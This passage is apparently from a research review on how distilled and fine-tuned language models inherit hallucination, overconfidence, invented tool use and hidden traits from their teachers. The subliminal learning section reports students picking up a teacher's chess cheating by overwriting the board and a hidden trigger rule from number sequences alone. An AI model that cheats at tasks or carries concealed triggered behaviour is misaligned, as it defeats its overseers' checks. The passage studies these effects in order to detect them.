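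Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has fitted, as fractions of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has fitted only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has fitted both halves should score 36.4%.

Training only on unknown facts did more damage. On questions the original model had answered reliably, accuracy was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

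However, forgetting a known fact differs from learning to guess. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in smaller open models, which lost about 15 percentage points on facts they had known. To find the cause, they taught models the countries of invented places with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If unknown facts taught a general habit of guessing, both kinds should do equal harm. With 10,000 invented places, accuracy on real facts fell by 10.3 points for the realistic names and 2.1 points for the identifiers. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 points for the identifiers.

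Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference between similar names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. A penalty for departing from an earlier copy of the model reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, so in this case distillation largely fixed the problem. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damages knowledge of old ones, and that mixing old facts back into the training data only partly helps.

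These experiments say little about questions the model could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied those questions with Llama 2 7B. Their hypothesis is that a model has trouble fitting unfamiliar examples one by one, so it learns the single "blind guess" that suits them best as a group:

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i).

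The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the label or reward for example i, and L is the training loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, P_unf is the average label, so this is policy averaging over everything unfamiliar to the model.

In one test, half the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training set had the answer B and half had the answer C. On new questions, the model's predictions moved closer to this even split as familiarity decreased. In another test, the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model gave that response more often to less familiar new questions. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions, how often the model gave that response no longer depended on familiarity.

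Rewards worked the same way. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. Models learned to guess when declining also scored −3, and to decline when declining scored 0.

The training labels therefore determine whether a model fabricates or declines when a question is beyond its knowledge. This could be a problem in distillation, because a teacher's "I don't know" reflects the limits of the teacher's knowledge, not the student's. Suppose the teacher can answer 90% of questions, including the 60% that the student can answer. The teacher then answers three-quarters of the questions the student cannot. From these labels, the student would learn to answer unfamiliar questions about three times in four, which is unsupported behaviour. This is an inference from Kang and colleagues' results, since they did not use answers from a stronger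 model.

### Inherited and unsupported confidence

A student can also inherit its teacher's overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher averaged 74.5% confidence on multiple-choice questions but only 44.7% accuracy. A student trained on the teacher's answer probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The paper then trained another student on probabilities from a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activity and whose confidence was close to its accuracy. This student had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. The better labels removed most of the overconfidence without giving the student any more information.

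Even a well-calibrated teacher, one whose confidence matches its accuracy, can pass on more confidence than its student's accuracy justifies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this mismatch can grow in tasks with many steps, because the student's errors lead it into situations that the teacher rarely encounters. The paper says that whether calibration transfers to smaller agents is largely untested.

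### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023, a prominent worry was that students copied only the surface of their teachers' answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters liked their fluent, confident and well-structured answers, but the models were less factual than ChatGPT, and training on broad imitation data did not improve their scores on a test of factual questions. The models did become less toxic, like ChatGPT. This difference fits the robotics results, because a prompt usually shows whether a polite refusal is appropriate but does not contain the facts needed to answer it.

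The finding no longer holds for all distillation. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) notes that small models trained on the long written reasoning of larger ones have reached competitive performance. But it also found that some students copied the form of reasoning without its logic. They repeated themselves or kept re-examining their work, and some never gave a final answer.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes students that reached a correct intermediate answer, began an unnecessary check and switched to a wrong answer. When the teacher continued from the same partial answer, it stayed correct 89% to 95% of the time. Checking probably helps only a student that can do it reliably, just as passing close to obstacles was safe only for PDM-Lite, which had exact control of its path.

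Tool use is easier to measure. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave models 296 requests that needed a particular tool, such as one for finding the current time in a town, but did not supply it. The right response was to say that the tool was unavailable. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B invented a tool or its output 34.8% of the time, while a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 74.3% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 62.5% and 96.3%.

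This could be unsupported behaviour, but the comparison doesn't establish that. The models in each pair differ in more than distillation. The comparison also leaves out R1, which might invent tools just as often. Reinforcement learning without a teacher also raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, from 34.8% to 90.2% when the model had to reason before acting, but only to 41.4% when it acted directly. Training a model to reason may therefore be the cause, with distillation as one way of doing it.

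Evidence from factual questions is also mixed. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that models, including those distilled from R1, gave false answers much more often after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that the effect depends on the whole training procedure, and that distillation alone introduces subtler fabrications than a fuller procedure does.

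### Do students inherit robustness?

A teacher that handles unfamiliar inputs well does not necessarily pass that ability on to its student. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) distilled small language models and tested them on out-of-distribution data, which comes from sources unlike the training set. One student learned to find answers in passages of text and was graded by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 70.6 on passages like those in its training set, 39.5 on news articles and 28.2 on a set of real search questions. A student that classified reviews as positive or negative lost only about one point when the source changed.

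Kannangara and Dutta blame both cues that students find in the distillation data and cues that mislead the teacher, which correspond to the student's own shortcuts and inherited ones. Their repair has three steps:

1. Another language model rewrites each training example in several ways without changing its meaning.
2. The researchers measure D, the average disagreement among the teacher's answers to the different versions.
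3. The student trains on all versions, with each example weighted in proportion to exp(−D/τ), where τ controls how quickly the weight falls.

With τ = 1, an example on which the teacher is perfectly consistent gets a relative weight of 1, and one with D = 1 gets 0.37.

The repair raised the score on search questions from 28.2 to 52.1, but the rewritten examples without the weights raised it to 51.9. Across 16 tests on changed data, the weights added 1.6 points on average. The gain in robustness came with a drop in the score on the original kind of passage, from 70.6 to 51.4.

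If the teacher applies a shortcut to every version of an example, its answers agree, so the example keeps its full weight despite the shortcut. The paper's proof excludes this case by assuming that the teacher's errors vary randomly between versions. Kannangara and Dutta report that the gap between teacher and student widens on changed data, but their main results cover only distilled students. Scores for the teacher and for a student trained without the teacher would help show which shortcuts came from the teacher.

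### Where the analogy breaks

Limited capacity and missing information can look alike, because either can make a student respond the same way to situations the teacher treats differently. But they have different remedies. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which, with student size and training budget fixed, stronger teachers produced better students up to a point, then worse ones. A larger training budget changed which teacher was best. More training cannot help a student that relies on cameras see a child hidden behind a van. So if the gap between teacher and student shrinks when the student gets larger or trains longer on the same inputs, at least part of the gap comes from capacity or fitting.

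Text can also carry the teacher's reasons, but these help only if the student can check them for itself. A steering label does not show that a child is behind the van, but a medical assistant can write that it is avoiding a drug because the patient's record lists an allergy. A student could learn from this to check for allergies, and to ask about them when it has no record. It could also learn to mention a record it never received, just as one student model in mathematics referred to a "reference solution" that only its teacher had.

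### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through training data that seem unrelated to it. In the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a system prompt made the teacher prefer owls. The teacher then wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The transfer failed when the teacher and student started from different base models.

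Policy averaging explains why the student's numbers resemble the teacher's, but not why the student's preference for owls changes. A student that matched the numbers equally well without changing its preference would have the same training loss.

A shared starting point could explain the link. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ, which includes its preference for owls. The teacher's outputs on number prompts change by about Jδ, where J describes how those outputs depend on the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference in outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJδ, and

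δ · JᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

If the numbers contain any trace of δ, the step moves the student partly in the same direction as the teacher, which can also give the student the preference for owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, attribute the general form of this argument to Cloud and colleagues.

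The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board, and trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher had a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. Its students partly picked up the rule, answering in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for the others, although their training data contained only numbers.

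The same researchers trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student with a different base model did not improve, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer is possible, but do not estimate how often it happens in commercial distillation.

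Tang and colleagues found that a shared base model helps a teacher's preference pass to its student but is not essential. With the same base model, 97% of students were more likely than any control student to name the target animal, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figure was 19%, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When students wrote ordinary text and the teacher scored each token, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

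Part of this transfer came from the teacher's scores, which included probabilities for animal words even though the text contained no animals. Removing those words from the loss sharply reduced the effect. With number sequences, some of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Random sequences with the teacher's number frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

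Researchers still disagree about how subliminal learning works. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training every weight. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that students imitate the teacher's individual internal activations, not its broader meaning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes from the dispute that transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, and that there is decent evidence of some transfer when they don't.

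### Practical checks

These results suggest several checks for engineers who distil a capable model. In the table, "tested" means that experiments on language models have used the check to detect a failure or shown that the remedy works. A student that passes a tested check may still be unsafe.

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Measure the student's confidence and willingness to decline using only its own inputs, and compare its confidence with its success rate over repeated attempts | Tested for single answers, including by Zhang and colleagues on self-distilled models. Largely untested for agents that take many steps |
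| Before training, find questions the student cannot answer, then remove them or label them "I don't know" | Tested in ordinary fine-tuning by Gekhman and colleagues and Kang and colleagues. Conjectural for answers written by a stronger model |
| Compare tool use before and after distillation, including when the right tool is missing | Tested before and after for the zoom tool in image models. For missing tools, Yin and colleagues compared only related models |
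| Test teacher, student and a student trained alone on rewritten inputs and new sources | Tested for distilled students by Kannangara and Dutta. The comparison with a student trained alone comes mainly from image classifiers |
| If teacher and student share a base model, test for unrelated traits against a student trained on the base model's outputs | Tested in controlled experiments by Dubiński and colleagues and Tang and colleagues. Conjectural as a check on commercial models |
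| Remove the teacher's extra information and see whether its safe behaviour changes | Conjectural for safety behaviour in language models |

The last check applies the parked-van example to text. Suppose a bank's assistant refuses to change a customer's address when the account record contains a fraud warning, which happens in 3% of requests. A student trained on the conversations without the records would refuse about 3% of requests at random. Its refusal rate could match the teacher's even though it refused the wrong customers.

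Engineers can detect this before training by running the teacher on the same requests without the records. If its refusals disappear or no longer match the warnings, the student needs either access to the records or a teacher that follows a rule the student can also apply, such as asking every customer for proof of identity.
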